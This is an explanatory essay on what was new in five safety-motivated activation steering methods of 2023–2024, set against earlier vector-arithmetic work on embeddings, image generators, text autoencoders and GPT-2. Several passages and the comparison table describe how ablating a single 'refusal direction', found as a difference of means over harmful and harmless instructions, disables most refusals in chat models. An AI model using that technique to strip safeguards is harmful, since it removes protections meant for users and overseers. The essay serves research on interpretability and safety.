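# What was technically new in the safety-motivated steering methods of 2023 and 2024

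## The five methods and how to compare them

Activation steering is a family of techniques that change what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes while it runs. It doesn't require retraining the model or rewording the prompt. A researcher picks a concept, such as honesty, works out which pattern of internal numbers goes with it, and strengthens or weakens that pattern during the run. Activation steering is also called "activation engineering" and "representation engineering", which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats as synonyms. Its appeal is mostly practical, since it usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and adds little computation when the model runs.

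Researchers worried about AI safety published five of the best-known methods between May 2023 and June 2024. The literature then grew fast, and by early 2025 Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues had more than 130 papers to review in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*.

The arithmetic is older than the five methods. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of the five, cites earlier work on word embeddings (vectors that stand for words) and on image generators in which a change to the internal code could put a smile on a face. So it is not obvious what the safety researchers invented and what they borrowed. To work that out, we need to describe all five methods in the same terms, which requires some knowledge of how a language model computes.

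### From tokens to activations

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that first look up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and then pass these vectors through a stack of similar layers. In GPT-2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model Turner and colleagues used for their main experiments, each vector has 1,600 numbers.

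This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. If x is a token's residual stream at the start of a layer, the layer computes

y = x + Attention(x, streams of earlier tokens)

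next x = y + MLP(y)

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token.

The attention part consists of many heads that run side by side. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. Each head works with a vector of often 64 or 128 numbers, much smaller than the residual stream, which has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The heads add their results independently, so a researcher can edit one head's output without changing those of the heads beside it.

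Elhage and colleagues point out two properties of the residual stream that explain much of why steering is possible. First, layers communicate through it only by addition, and whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. A vector that a researcher adds by hand before layer 6 therefore reaches the later layers in the same way as a vector that layer 5 produced. Second, the axes have no special status. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's matrices to match, and get the same behaviour, so there is little reason to expect the 417th number to mean anything by itself. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors in activation space that they treat as representing a concept regardless of length.

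The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts correspond to directions, from a strong version, in which all do. They find much better support for the weak version. Steering honesty or refusal requires only that the concept being steered correspond to a direction.

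A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. Training also needs backward passes. A backward pass starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was, and works back through the network to find the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each adjustable number. The training program repeatedly uses the gradient to make small changes to those numbers that lower the loss. Turner and colleagues' main claim to novelty is that they compute a steering vector with forward passes, whereas earlier work had learned one with backward passes. They still have to choose a layer and a strength, which they do by trying a grid of values.

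### Four choices

Every method of this kind is defined by four choices: what data to use to define the concept, how to turn activations into a direction, where to make the edit, and what operation to apply there. These condense the framework of Wehner and colleagues, who divide the work into identifying a representation and then controlling it.

The data are usually two groups of texts, one with the property and one without. The smallest version is a contrastive pair, two inputs that differ in one property, such as "Love" and "Hate". Wehner and colleagues prefer matched pairs to unrelated groups of texts because matching isolates the concept better, but they note that pairs are hard to find for some concepts.

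The simplest rule subtracts one activation from another. With more data, the researcher can take the difference of means, the average activation over the examples with the property minus the average over those without it:

v = mean(with) − mean(without)

If the examples come in pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector. Pairing helps by making the two groups similar in everything except the concept. Two other rules make fuller use of the data. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict the property from activations, and its weights can serve as a direction. Principal component analysis takes a set of difference vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most.

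To specify the place of an edit, a researcher has to name the layer, the component (the residual stream or particular attention heads) and the tokens. She can read activations in one place to find the direction and make the edit in another.

For the operation there are two main candidates. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) sets them side by side, and in slightly simplified notation they are

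adding: x′ = x + c·v

removing: x′ = x − (u·x)u

Here v is the steering vector, c is a coefficient that sets the strength, and u is v rescaled to length 1. The product u·x measures how far the activation x extends along u. Directional ablation subtracts that much of u, leaving the activation with no component in that direction. Some accounts of steering don't cover this edit. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), for example, describes steering in three steps, the last of which is to add the vector. That fits four of the five methods well enough, but leaves out the edit the fifth is known for.

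### The five methods

Activation addition subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another and adds the scaled difference to the residual stream. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) edited activations in a few dozen attention heads instead and took its directions from answers labelled true or false. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) set out to use one direction both to detect a concept and to change it. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged activation differences over many question pairs, where activation addition had used one pair of prompts. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) removed a direction from chat models (models further trained to follow instructions and decline some requests),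 which disabled most of their refusals.

| Method | Authors and date | Data | Rule | Place of the edit | Operation | Models (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Turner and colleagues, May 2023 (post) and August 2023 (paper) | One pair of prompts | Difference of two activations | Residual stream entering one layer, at the start of the prompt | Add | GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) |
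| Inference-time intervention | Li and colleagues, June 2023 | Answers labelled true or false | Difference of means; linear probes select the heads | 48 attention heads, at each new token | Add | LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna (7 billion) |
| Representation engineering | Zou and colleagues, October 2023 | Contrasting prompts or unlabelled examples, typically 5 to 128 | First principal component of paired differences | Activations at several layers | Add, add conditionally, or remove | LLaMA-2-Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion), Vicuna (33 billion) |
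| Contrastive activation addition | Panickssery and colleagues, December 2023 | Multiple-choice questions, each with two opposite answers | Difference of means | Residual stream at one layer, at every token after the prompt | Add or subtract | Llama 2 Chat (7 and 13 billion) |
| Ablation of a refusal direction | Arditi and colleagues, June 2024 | 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions | Difference of means | Residual stream at every layer and token | Remove; also add, at one layer | 13 chat models (1.8 to 72 billion) |

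Three of the five methods (inference-time intervention, contrastive activation addition and the refusal work) compute a steering direction as the difference between mean activations. They differ mainly in the data and the part of the model they use.

The row for representation engineering is the most simplified. Zou and colleagues offer several tools, and the principal component, which they call a reading vector, is only one of them. Another is the contrast vector, which they get by running the user's own input under two opposite instructions and taking the difference between the resulting activations, so the direction changes with every input. A third tool trains small additional matrices, and so does use gradients. They use the 70-billion-parameter model in experiments on reading truthfulness from activations on the TruthfulQA benchmark, but they compare steering methods on that benchmark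 using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

The table's distinction between editing activations and editing weights is not always firm, because some activation edits can be made as weight edits. Li and colleagues note that their edit adds the same vector at a given layer every time, so it can be stored permanently in the layer's bias, a constant the layer already adds. Arditi and colleagues likewise turn their removal into a one-time change to the model's matrices, with equivalent results. Activation addition is harder to convert because it changes only the first few token positions, while a bias acts on all of them.

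These methods don't seem to have been entirely independent of one another, so an idea that appears in several rows may have been new in only one of them. Bartoszcze and colleagues write that the common framework behind the first four developed in parallel. That seems right for the two earliest, since Turner and colleagues describe inference-time intervention as an independent development of a similar idea, but it fits the later ones less well. Zou and colleagues use a variant of activation addition as one of their baselines, and Panickssery and colleagues present their method as similar to activation addition but with a whole dataset of pairs. Some researchers also worked on more than one method. Alexander Turner worked on both activation addition and its contrastive successor, and Nina Panickssery worked on the successor and the refusal paper.

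### A toy example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first rises with a text's friendliness and the second with its formality. Two friendly texts give (3,1) and (5,3), which average to (4,2). Two neutral texts give (0,1) and (2,3), which average to (1,2). The difference of means is (3,0). Formality cancels out because each group contains one informal and one formal text.

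Adding the steering vector (3,0) to a new activation, (1,4), gives (4,4), which is friendlier and just as formal. To remove the direction instead, we first rescale (3,0) to length 1, which gives (1,0). The new activation extends 1 unit in that direction, and subtracting this component leaves (0,4).

Adding the steering vector moves every activation by the same amount. Removing its direction moves each activation by however much of that direction it contains, so (5,3) loses 5 units and (0,1) does not move. Removing also differs from subtracting the vector, which would take (1,4) to (−2,4), past zero on the first number. The vector's length matters for adding but not for removing. Removal does not quite restore neutrality, because it sets the first number to 0 and the neutral texts average 1.

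A vector computed from a single pair of texts can mix in an unrelated trait. If the researcher compares the formal friendly text with the informal neutral one, she gets (5,3) − (0,1) = (5,2), which includes a difference in formality. Adding this vector to (1,4) gives (6,6), which is friendlier but also more formal. Removing its direction from (1,4) leaves roughly (−1.2, 3.1), which also changes the formality unintentionally.

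The two informal texts alone give (3,1) − (0,1) = (3,0), the same answer as the full average. But the researcher can't tell from a single difference vector whether it matches that average. With the other two texts, (3,1) and (2,3), she would get a second difference of (1,−2), and the average of (5,2) and (1,−2) is again (3,0) because the errors cancel. Panickssery and colleagues rely on this effect when they argue that hundreds of varied pairs reduce the noise in a steering vector. If every friendly text had been formal and every neutral one informal, however, the average would have included formality no matter how many texts went into it.

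The other rules can give different directions for the same four points. The linear classifier that separates the two groups by the widest margin scores each point by the first number minus the second. Both friendly texts score 2 and both neutral ones score −1, so it distinguishes the groups perfectly. But adding a multiple of its direction, (1,−1), makes a text less formal as well as friendlier. A direction that separates two groups well may therefore be a poor choice for moving a text from one group to the other.

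Principal component analysis recovers (1,0) from the matched differences if one first flips the sign of every other difference, as Zou and colleagues do for behaviours such as honesty. Without the flip, both differences are (3,0), so they don't vary around their average and the standard procedure finds no direction. The recovered direction has no natural length and its sign is arbitrary, so the researcher must determine some other way which end is "friendly".

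Real activations have thousands of numbers and the concept seldom lies along an axis. The formulas are the same.

### Four senses of "new"

A method can be new in at least four senses, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

An operation is new if nobody had performed the same arithmetic on a network's internal vectors before. The test is to write the rule and the edit as formulas, drop the names their inventors gave them, and look for the same formulas in earlier work. This standard is demanding, because subtracting two averages would fail it if someone had already done so with word vectors, even in a very different setting.

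A method is a new combination if its formulas all have precedents but no earlier procedure had combined the same rule, place and operation. Turner and colleagues come close to claiming this for activation addition. They classify previous work by whether it changes weights or activations and by how it finds the change. In that classification, activation addition is the only method that gets its vector from the difference between two prompts.

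A new application uses a known operation on a new kind of model or a new behaviour, for example on a language model instead of an image generator, or on the refusal of a request instead of the sentiment of a text. This can still be hard, because the operation may not work in the new setting. The arithmetic in the toy example is always correct, but it can't show that a model will still write sensible English after someone changes its activations midway through its computation.

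The fourth sense is a new empirical finding about models. Turner and colleagues list as their first contribution that GPT-2 tolerates combining several forward passes, though it wasn't trained to. Arditi and colleagues report that a single direction controls refusal in each of 13 chat models. Both findings would be just as interesting if the formulas behind them were decades old.

The same method can be new in several of these senses at once. Whether it counts as new also depends largely on how specifically one describes the precedent. "Adding a vector" has many precedents, while "adding the difference between 'Love' and 'Hate' before layer 6 of GPT-2-XL" almost certainly had none before 2023, but neither fact shows whether the method was new. The four choices describe methods at a level between these two. If an earlier method used the same rule and operation, the arithmetic was not new,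 and any novelty must be in the data, the place, the model or the result.

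## Subtracting averages in word embeddings and image generators, 2013 to 2020

Long before the steering papers, researchers began subtracting averages and adding the difference, with word vectors in 2013, pictures of faces in 2015 and whole sentences in 2017. They had also already found several of the ways the method fails.

### King, man and woman

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took their word vectors from the input layer of a small language model. They noticed that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector, so that apple − apples is close to car − cars. To answer the question "man is to king as woman is to what?", they computed

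y = king − man + woman

and looked for the word whose vector pointed most nearly in the direction of y. The answer was "queen". On 8,000 questions about grammar (see is to saw as return is to what?), their best vectors gave the right word almost 40% of the time. Guessing gets a small fraction of 1%.

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the faster training methods known as word2vec. Its best vectors correctly answered about 66% of nearly 20,000 questions. Defining a relation by the average difference vector of ten example pairs, instead of by a single pair, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. Panickssery and colleagues made the same change to activation addition a decade later, for much the same reason.

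One set of vectors wrongly produced "larger" as the word that is to "small" as "bigger" is to "big", and "plutonium" as the chemical symbol of uranium. Both answers are related to the words in the question, but not in the way requested, so it is unclear how much the subtraction contributes.

The scores also depend on the search skipping the three words in the question, so "king", "man" and "woman" can never be the answer. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) dropped this rule and found that the word closest to y was the starting word ("woman" in this example) in 93% of cases. Ignoring the other two words and returning the starting word's nearest neighbour got 70% of the plurals right, and moving in the opposite direction to the difference vector still got 45%. Across all categories, the full arithmetic got 60% right and the nearest-neighbour method about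 24%, so the difference vector does carry information, but less than the headline scores suggest.

The 93% figure is not a serious problem for steering, because a steering researcher can raise the coefficient until the output changes, whereas an analogy test always adds the difference vector exactly once. A more relevant worry is that word pairs in the same relation may not have similar difference vectors. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) concludes that the vectors are not similar enough to support the arithmetic. *Analogies Explained* (2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect only a rough match. The sum lands near "queen" to the extent that "man" and "queen" together paraphrase "king" and "woman", and statistical dependence within each pair adds further error.

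The analogy work did not control a model. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig took their vectors from a language model and could have fed y back into it as if it were a word, but instead they searched the vocabulary for the word whose vector was closest to y.

### From three faces to two hundred thousand

An image generator is a harder test, because it turns the edited vector itself into a picture. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) trained a GAN on about 350,000 faces. They subtracted the codes of men without glasses from those of men with glasses, then added the codes of women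 without glasses. The generator turned the result into images of women with glasses.

Results from one image per concept were unstable, but averaging the codes of three images per concept made them consistent. Doing the same arithmetic on pixels gave only a noisy overlap of faces. The team also built a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right. Adding varying amounts of it to the codes of other faces turned their heads.

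A less famous experiment in the same paper is closer to activation steering because it edits a hidden layer of the generator rather than its input. Radford and colleagues drew boxes around 52 windows in generated pictures of bedrooms. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict from the activations at one of the last layers whether a location belonged to a window. They switched off all 200 feature maps (sets of activations that respond to the same pattern across the picture) to which the classifier gave a positive weight. The generator mostly replaced the windows with other things, such as doors and mirrors, with some loss of quality. Switching off whole feature maps is cruder than removing a direction, but this 2015 experiment already used a linear probe to choose an edit to a generative model's hidden activations.

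Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, added an encoder, a network that turns an existing photograph into a code, which a plain GAN can't do. This let them use labelled photographs from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 pictures of faces with labels for 40 attributes such as eyeglasses and bangs. For each attribute, they subtracted the average code of the faces without it from the average code of the faces with it, and added the resulting vector to the codes of other faces. Three of the five steering methods later used the same rule. The model had learned directions for these attributes without seeing the labels during training. Larsen and colleagues warned that the method would have trouble with attributes that tend to occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick, and in their own pictures adding the vector for "male"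 also added a moustache.

### The smile vector

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, met this problem in an online service that added smiles to photographs or took them away. When the service removed a smile, the face also became more masculine. The cause was in the data. In CelebA, men make up 35% of the smiling faces but 48% of the faces that aren't smiling. Suppose, as a simplification, that the code of a face is a sum of separate parts for smiling and for maleness. The smile vector is then

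v = smile + (0.35 − 0.48)·male = smile − 0.13·male

and subtracting it adds a little maleness. As in the toy example, more data of the same kind would not help.

White fixed this by duplicating photographs until the proportion of men was the same among smiling and unsmiling faces, which makes the term in brackets zero. Balancing also works for attributes that go together in life and not just in the sample. An open mouth appears in 75% of the smiling faces and 23% of the others, and balancing gave separate vectors for smiling and for an open mouth. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) later balanced several attributes at once, and took its directions from linear classifiers instead of averages.

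Balancing requires a label for the unwanted trait, and White did not always have one. A vector meant to remove blur also made pictures brighter, apparently because the people who labelled CelebA tended to call dark pictures blurry, and there was no label for brightness. So White applied a blur filter to ordinary photographs, encoded the originals and the blurred copies, and subtracted the two averages. Each original and its copy differed only in blur, which made them a contrastive pair, though White did not call them that. The new vector removed blur without brightening the pictures.

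White also used these vectors for detection. The dot product of a face's code with the smile vector gives a smile score, and a cut-off turns the score into a classifier. Across the CelebA attributes, such classifiers averaged 86% accuracy with one generative model and 84% with another, while the best system in White's comparison averaged 87%. Accuracy for smiling varied much more between the two models, from 87% to 68%, so the method did not guarantee a good detector for every model.

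### Editing the hidden layers of a classifier

The smile vector changes the code that goes into a generator. *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes* (Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to the hidden layers of VGG-19, an existing network that sorts photographs into object categories and can't produce images. The method has four steps.

1. Run faces with the attribute and faces without it through VGG-19, and record the activations at three layers.
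2. Take the difference of means, w.
3. Run the target photograph x through the same network, which gives activations φ(x), and compute φ(x) + α·w.
4. Search for an image z whose own activations φ(z) are as close as possible to the edited ones, with a small penalty for jagged pixels.

The first three steps are the arithmetic of contrastive activation addition, including the coefficient α, applied to a network that nobody had trained for editing. The fourth step differs because of what the network outputs. When a researcher edits a language model's activations, the remaining layers turn the edited activations into text. The remaining layers of VGG-19 would have turned them into an object category, so Upchurch and colleagues, who had found the direction without gradients, had to use gradient descent to recover an image. This took 20 seconds for a small image and five minutes for one of 1280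 × 960 pixels.

Deep Feature Interpolation worked well for such a simple method. In a blind test, online workers compared its images with those from the autoencoder of Larsen and colleagues, and chose the one that better showed an attribute while preserving the person's identity. They preferred Deep Feature Interpolation by 12 to 1 overall, with ratios ranging from 4.6 to 1 for ageing to 38 to 1 for glasses. The test used only 38 photographs, all of men, but it suggested that a network trained only to recognise things can have activations as suitable for editing as those of a network trained to generate them.

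Upchurch and colleagues averaged only the 100 faces in each group that were most similar to the target, to avoid mixing in age or race, so the vector changed with every photograph. When they used too few faces, the new parts of an image didn't match the old ones. Using too many gave one face two nose tips, because the average mixed heads facing left with heads facing right. The faces also had to be in the same position in every picture, because VGG-19's activations depend on where a feature appears.

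### Changing the tense of a sentence

Turner and colleagues cite Larsen, White and the word2vec papers, but not Deep Feature Interpolation or the researchers who had already extended the method from images to sentences.

Those researchers used text autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses a sentence into one code and a decoder writes the sentence out again, word by word. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, shifted the codes by difference vectors to change a verb, a subject or a modifier. Their success rates ran from 70% for "several" to 92% for "man", but an attempt counted as a success if even one of 100 sampled outputs contained the change. The edits were also not very precise. In one published success, changing a boy into a man also changed his skateboard into a horse.

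The decoder in this work received the code as an extra input at every word. In a standard recurrent network, adding a difference vector v to the code therefore adds the same vector (v times a weight matrix) to the decoder's internal sums at every step. This is a partial precedent in text for inference-time intervention, which adds a constant vector at each new token.

In a fuller test, reported in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) averaged the codes of 100 past-tense sentences and those of 100 present-tense sentences, then used the difference between the two averages to switch the tense of new sentences. Human judges accepted about 45% of the results they could assess. The team made a sentiment vector for restaurant and other reviews in the same way, and tried it at three strengths on two autoencoders.

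| Autoencoder | Multiple of the sentiment vector | Sentiment changed | Overlap with original (BLEU) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 7.2% | 86.0 | 33.7 |
| Standard | 1.5 | 25.1% | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| Standard | 2 | 57.5% | 27.4 | 139.8 |
| Denoising | 1 | 36.2% | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| Denoising | 1.5 | 73.6% | 18.2 | 54.1 |
| Denoising | 2 | 91.8% | 7.3 | 61.8 |

BLEU measures how much of the original wording survives, and perplexity measures how poorly a separate language model predicts the output. A larger multiple changes the sentiment more often but damages the sentence more, as also happens when the coefficient of a steering vector is too high. At a multiple of 1, a complaint that the food was tasteless and slimy became praise for "tremendous and fresh" food. At 2, it became a statement that the food was gigantic.

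Shen and colleagues proved, under idealised assumptions, that ordinary training does not push an autoencoder to place similar sentences near each other. It can reproduce every sentence perfectly from codes scattered at random, and adding and subtracting such codes gives no meaningful result. They trained their denoising autoencoder to restore missing words in sentences, which pushes the codes of similar sentences together. They therefore had to train a model specifically to support the arithmetic. Turner and colleagues found that GPT-2 supported it without such training, which the earlier results had not guaranteed.

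The test became routine. *Unified Generation, Reconstruction, and Representation* (2024) still uses it to judge the quality of a text model's codes. It averages the codes of 100 positive sentences and those of 100 negative sentences, then tries multiples of the difference from 1 upwards.

### Which choices were left

Researchers in this literature had largely settled two of the four choices that define a steering method. The rule was the difference of means, preferably over several examples and with the groups balanced or paired. The operation was to add the difference with an adjustable coefficient, and researchers knew what happened when the coefficient was too large. The arithmetic in a steering paper that averages, subtracts and adds is therefore not new. Removing a direction has a separate history, which includes work on gender in word embeddings.

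These researchers had only partly worked out how to choose the data. They collected examples of a concept using human labels, a grammar parser, an image filter or their own visual inspection, but did not specify the concept by writing a prompt such as "Love" and recording how a language model processed it.

The earlier methods also rarely required choosing where to make the edit. A face generator or a sentence decoder starts from a single code, which is the obvious thing to change. The window experiment and Deep Feature Interpolation did change activations in hidden layers, but in networks that process a whole picture in one pass. A transformer language model has no single code for the text it is about to write, only separate activations for each token and layer. Its earlier output is also part of its input, so an edit that produces one wrong word can affect every word after it. The sentence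 decoders also wrote one word at a time, but from a code that summarised the whole sentence in advance.

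## Where the vector is added: the residual stream and attention heads

Before transformers became standard, language models were recurrent networks, which read text one symbol at a time and carry everything they remember in a single hidden state that researchers could edit. Researchers set part of that state by hand in 2017, were changing transformer activations by 2019, and had added vectors to the residual stream well before May 2023.

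### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 hidden units to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained linear classifiers on the hidden state to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and found that the classifiers relied almost entirely on one unit. A cut-off on that unit's value correctly classified 92.3% of a set of film reviews, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

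To control the network, they fixed this unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated text. Fixing it at 1 produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and fixing it at −1 produced complaints about a waste of time and money. The evidence for control is a set of samples rather than a success rate, and some of the negative reviews contained cheerful sentences. But the experiment already used one feature of a language model's hidden state both to detect a concept and to control it.

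Radford and colleagues overwrote the value of a single unit, whereas most later methods add a vector. They were also lucky that one unit was devoted almost entirely to sentiment. Such a unit is unlikely in a transformer's residual stream, where the axes have no special status.

### Gradient edits to GPT-2

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) edited the keys and values in a transformer, the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Each attention head computes these two vectors for every token. A token's key helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to it, and its value is the information they receive from it. Software stores the keys and values of past tokens to avoid recomputing them. Dathathri and colleagues edited this store, H, because past tokens affect future predictions only through it.

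Their method goes through four steps for every new token.

1. Run the model forward and score how well the text fits the desired attribute a. The scorer is either a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier.
2. Run backward to find g, the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH), and update the change to the store: ΔH ← ΔH + α·g/‖g‖^γ. Here α is the step size and γ controls how far the gradient's length matters.
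3. Repeat this 3 to 10 times, with a penalty for moving away from the unedited model's predictions.
4. Run forward with the edited store, mix the resulting probabilities with the original ones, and pick the next token.

Human judges found 46.9% of the edited texts to be on topic, compared with 11.1% of the unedited texts, but rated the edited texts slightly less fluent (3.39 out of 5, compared with 3.60). For sentiment, the edit raised accuracy from 19.3% to 39.6%, but generating several unedited texts and keeping the one with the best score did just as well, at 41.5%. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 73.7%. Dathathri and colleagues also applied the edit to safety, using a toxicity classifier as the scorer to cut the share of toxic output from 63.6% to 4.6% on prompts designed to provoke it.

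The method finds a change that applies only to one point in one text, so it doesn't produce a reusable vector. It also needs several backward passes per token.

Brown, Wingate and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Neural Programming Interfaces*, moved the backward passes into training. They trained a separate network that takes the activations of two layers of a small GPT-2 as input and outputs numbers to add to those activations on a second forward pass. During training, one classifier checked for the desired content, and another was trained to distinguish edited activations from natural ones, which discouraged edits that pushed GPT-2 into states it would never reach by itself. In one test, the target word "cat" appeared in 48.8% of the edited outputs, compared with 23.2% of those from Plug and Play Language Models and none of the unedited ones.

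The edit lowered the rate of offensive language from 28.4% to 17.6%. Simply changing the probabilities of the unwanted words when picking each token lowered it to 16.6%, so editing the hidden layers was not an especially good way to ban a list of words.

Brown and colleagues say their edit adds to "hidden states", the usual name for what one layer passes to the next, which in GPT-2 is the residual stream. So researchers were apparently adding vectors to the residual stream by 2020, but they used a trained network to compute new vectors for each context.

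### One vector per sentence

*Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?* (2019) showed that a fixed vector was enough to control a recurrent network. Nishant Subramani's team froze the network and trained one vector, added to the hidden state at every step, until the network produced a chosen sentence. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) reports that the largest network reproduced at least 99% of the tokens, but that finding the vectors was very slow.

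Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, did the same with the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters and 12 layers, and coined the term "steering vector". For a target sentence with tokens x₁ to x_T, they start from a random vector z and use gradient descent to find

ẑ = the z that maximises Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

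while GPT-2's own weights stay fixed. They then give the model a marker for the start of a text, add ẑ, and let it write by always taking the most probable token. The test set had 256 sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. The scores below are BLEU, where 100 means that the model reproduced the sentences exactly.

| Where ẑ is added | At every token | At the first token only |
|---|---|---|
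| Embedding, before the first layer | 34.0 | – |
| After attention in layer 6 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| After the MLP in layer 7 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| After attention and MLP in all layers | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Just before the output | 6.7 | – |

Anything added after attention or an MLP joins the residual stream, so the rows for layers 6 and 7 describe edits to the residual stream in the middle of the network. Adding a vector just before the output fails because it changes each word's score by the same amount at every token, which can make certain words more likely but can't put them in order. When the vector is added in the middle layers, later layers can still turn it into a sequence of words.

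Near-perfect recovery may be less impressive than it looks, because the vector is large enough to store the sentence outright. Subramani and colleagues calculate that its 768 numbers take up 1,536 bytes at 16-bit precision, while a 128-word sentence takes about 896 bytes as plain text. They therefore repeated the test with random strings of tokens and with shuffled sentences. Recovery was best for real sentences, worse for shuffled ones and worst for random strings, so the vectors do rely on what GPT-2 learned about English.

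They also tried placing trained vectors in front of the input, as if they were extra words. On the sentences from books, one such vector scored 81.7 and fifty scored 98.5, both below the score for a single vector added in the middle of the network. This is decent evidence that where an edit is made matters, independently of how much information the edit carries.

To steer toward a concept rather than recover a particular sentence, Subramani and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp reviews, found a vector for each review, and subtracted the average of one group from the average of the other. They then added a multiple of the difference to the vector of a new sentence. "The desserts were very bland" came out unchanged at multiples up to 1, but at 1.5 the desserts became "very tasty". Steering from positive to negative worked less well, and at 1.5 "the taste is excellent!" became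 repetitive text about bitter taste.

Overall, the method changed sentiment about as well as the text autoencoders of Shen and colleagues, and it didn't require training an autoencoder. Techniques borrowed from machine translation did much better, although on a different test set.

By 2022, Subramani and colleagues had added a difference of means to the residual stream of a frozen GPT-2 to change the sentiment of its output. This is the closest precedent for the safety-motivated methods, but it averages vectors that gradient descent finds separately for each review, rather than vectors the model produces as it reads. The sentence to be edited needs its own vector too, so the method rewrites a known sentence, whereas later methods steer text that the model has yet to write. The space of vectors also had large gaps. When Subramani and colleagues drew 24 vectors at random from the region that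 the Yelp vectors occupy, only 5 made GPT-2 write a full sentence.

In the 2026 retrospective, Subramani presents this as the first demonstration that concept steering during generation was possible. That claim is too broad, since Dathathri and colleagues had steered topic and sentiment in 2019, and the sentiment neuron is older still. It is more plausible if limited to fixed vectors in transformers. Subramani also notes that the term "steering vector" has changed meaning. It originally referred only to a vector that made the model write one particular sentence exactly.

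### Editing a board and a biography

Work on probes also led to residual-stream edits. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. A small non-linear network, used as a probe, could still read the state of each square from the activations after a layer, with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

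A probe can find information that the model never uses. To rule this out, Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose an altered board B′ that differed in one square, and changed the activation x of the latest token until the probe reported B′:

x′ = x − α·∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's output p(x) is from B′. They repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen one to the last, because attention in the later layers would otherwise bring in information about the original board from earlier tokens. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could reach that board.

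This edit needed gradient descent because linear probes had failed, with error rates above 20%. In March 2023, Neel Nanda found that the probes had been looking for the wrong thing. Othello-GPT plays both sides, and it tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" worked almost perfectly. As Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes, it was then possible to change a disc's owner by reversing the activation's component along the probe direction at a single layer:

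x′ = x − 2(u·x)u

This is directional ablation with twice as much subtracted. Nanda called it the weakest part of the investigation because it took some tuning and rested on a few examples. In September, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) ran a systematic test in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, adding a multiple of the probe direction to the residual stream at every layer. Across 1,000 positions, the model's predictions averaged 0.10 errors, against 0.12 with the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit.

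A linear probe makes gradient descent unnecessary because its gradient points in the same direction at every activation. A yes-or-no probe with weights θ gives an activation x the probability p = sigmoid(θ·x), and the gradient of log p with respect to x is (1 − p)θ. Any number of gradient steps therefore adds up to a multiple of θ. With a non-linear probe, the gradient's direction varies between activations, so the edit must be recomputed for each one.

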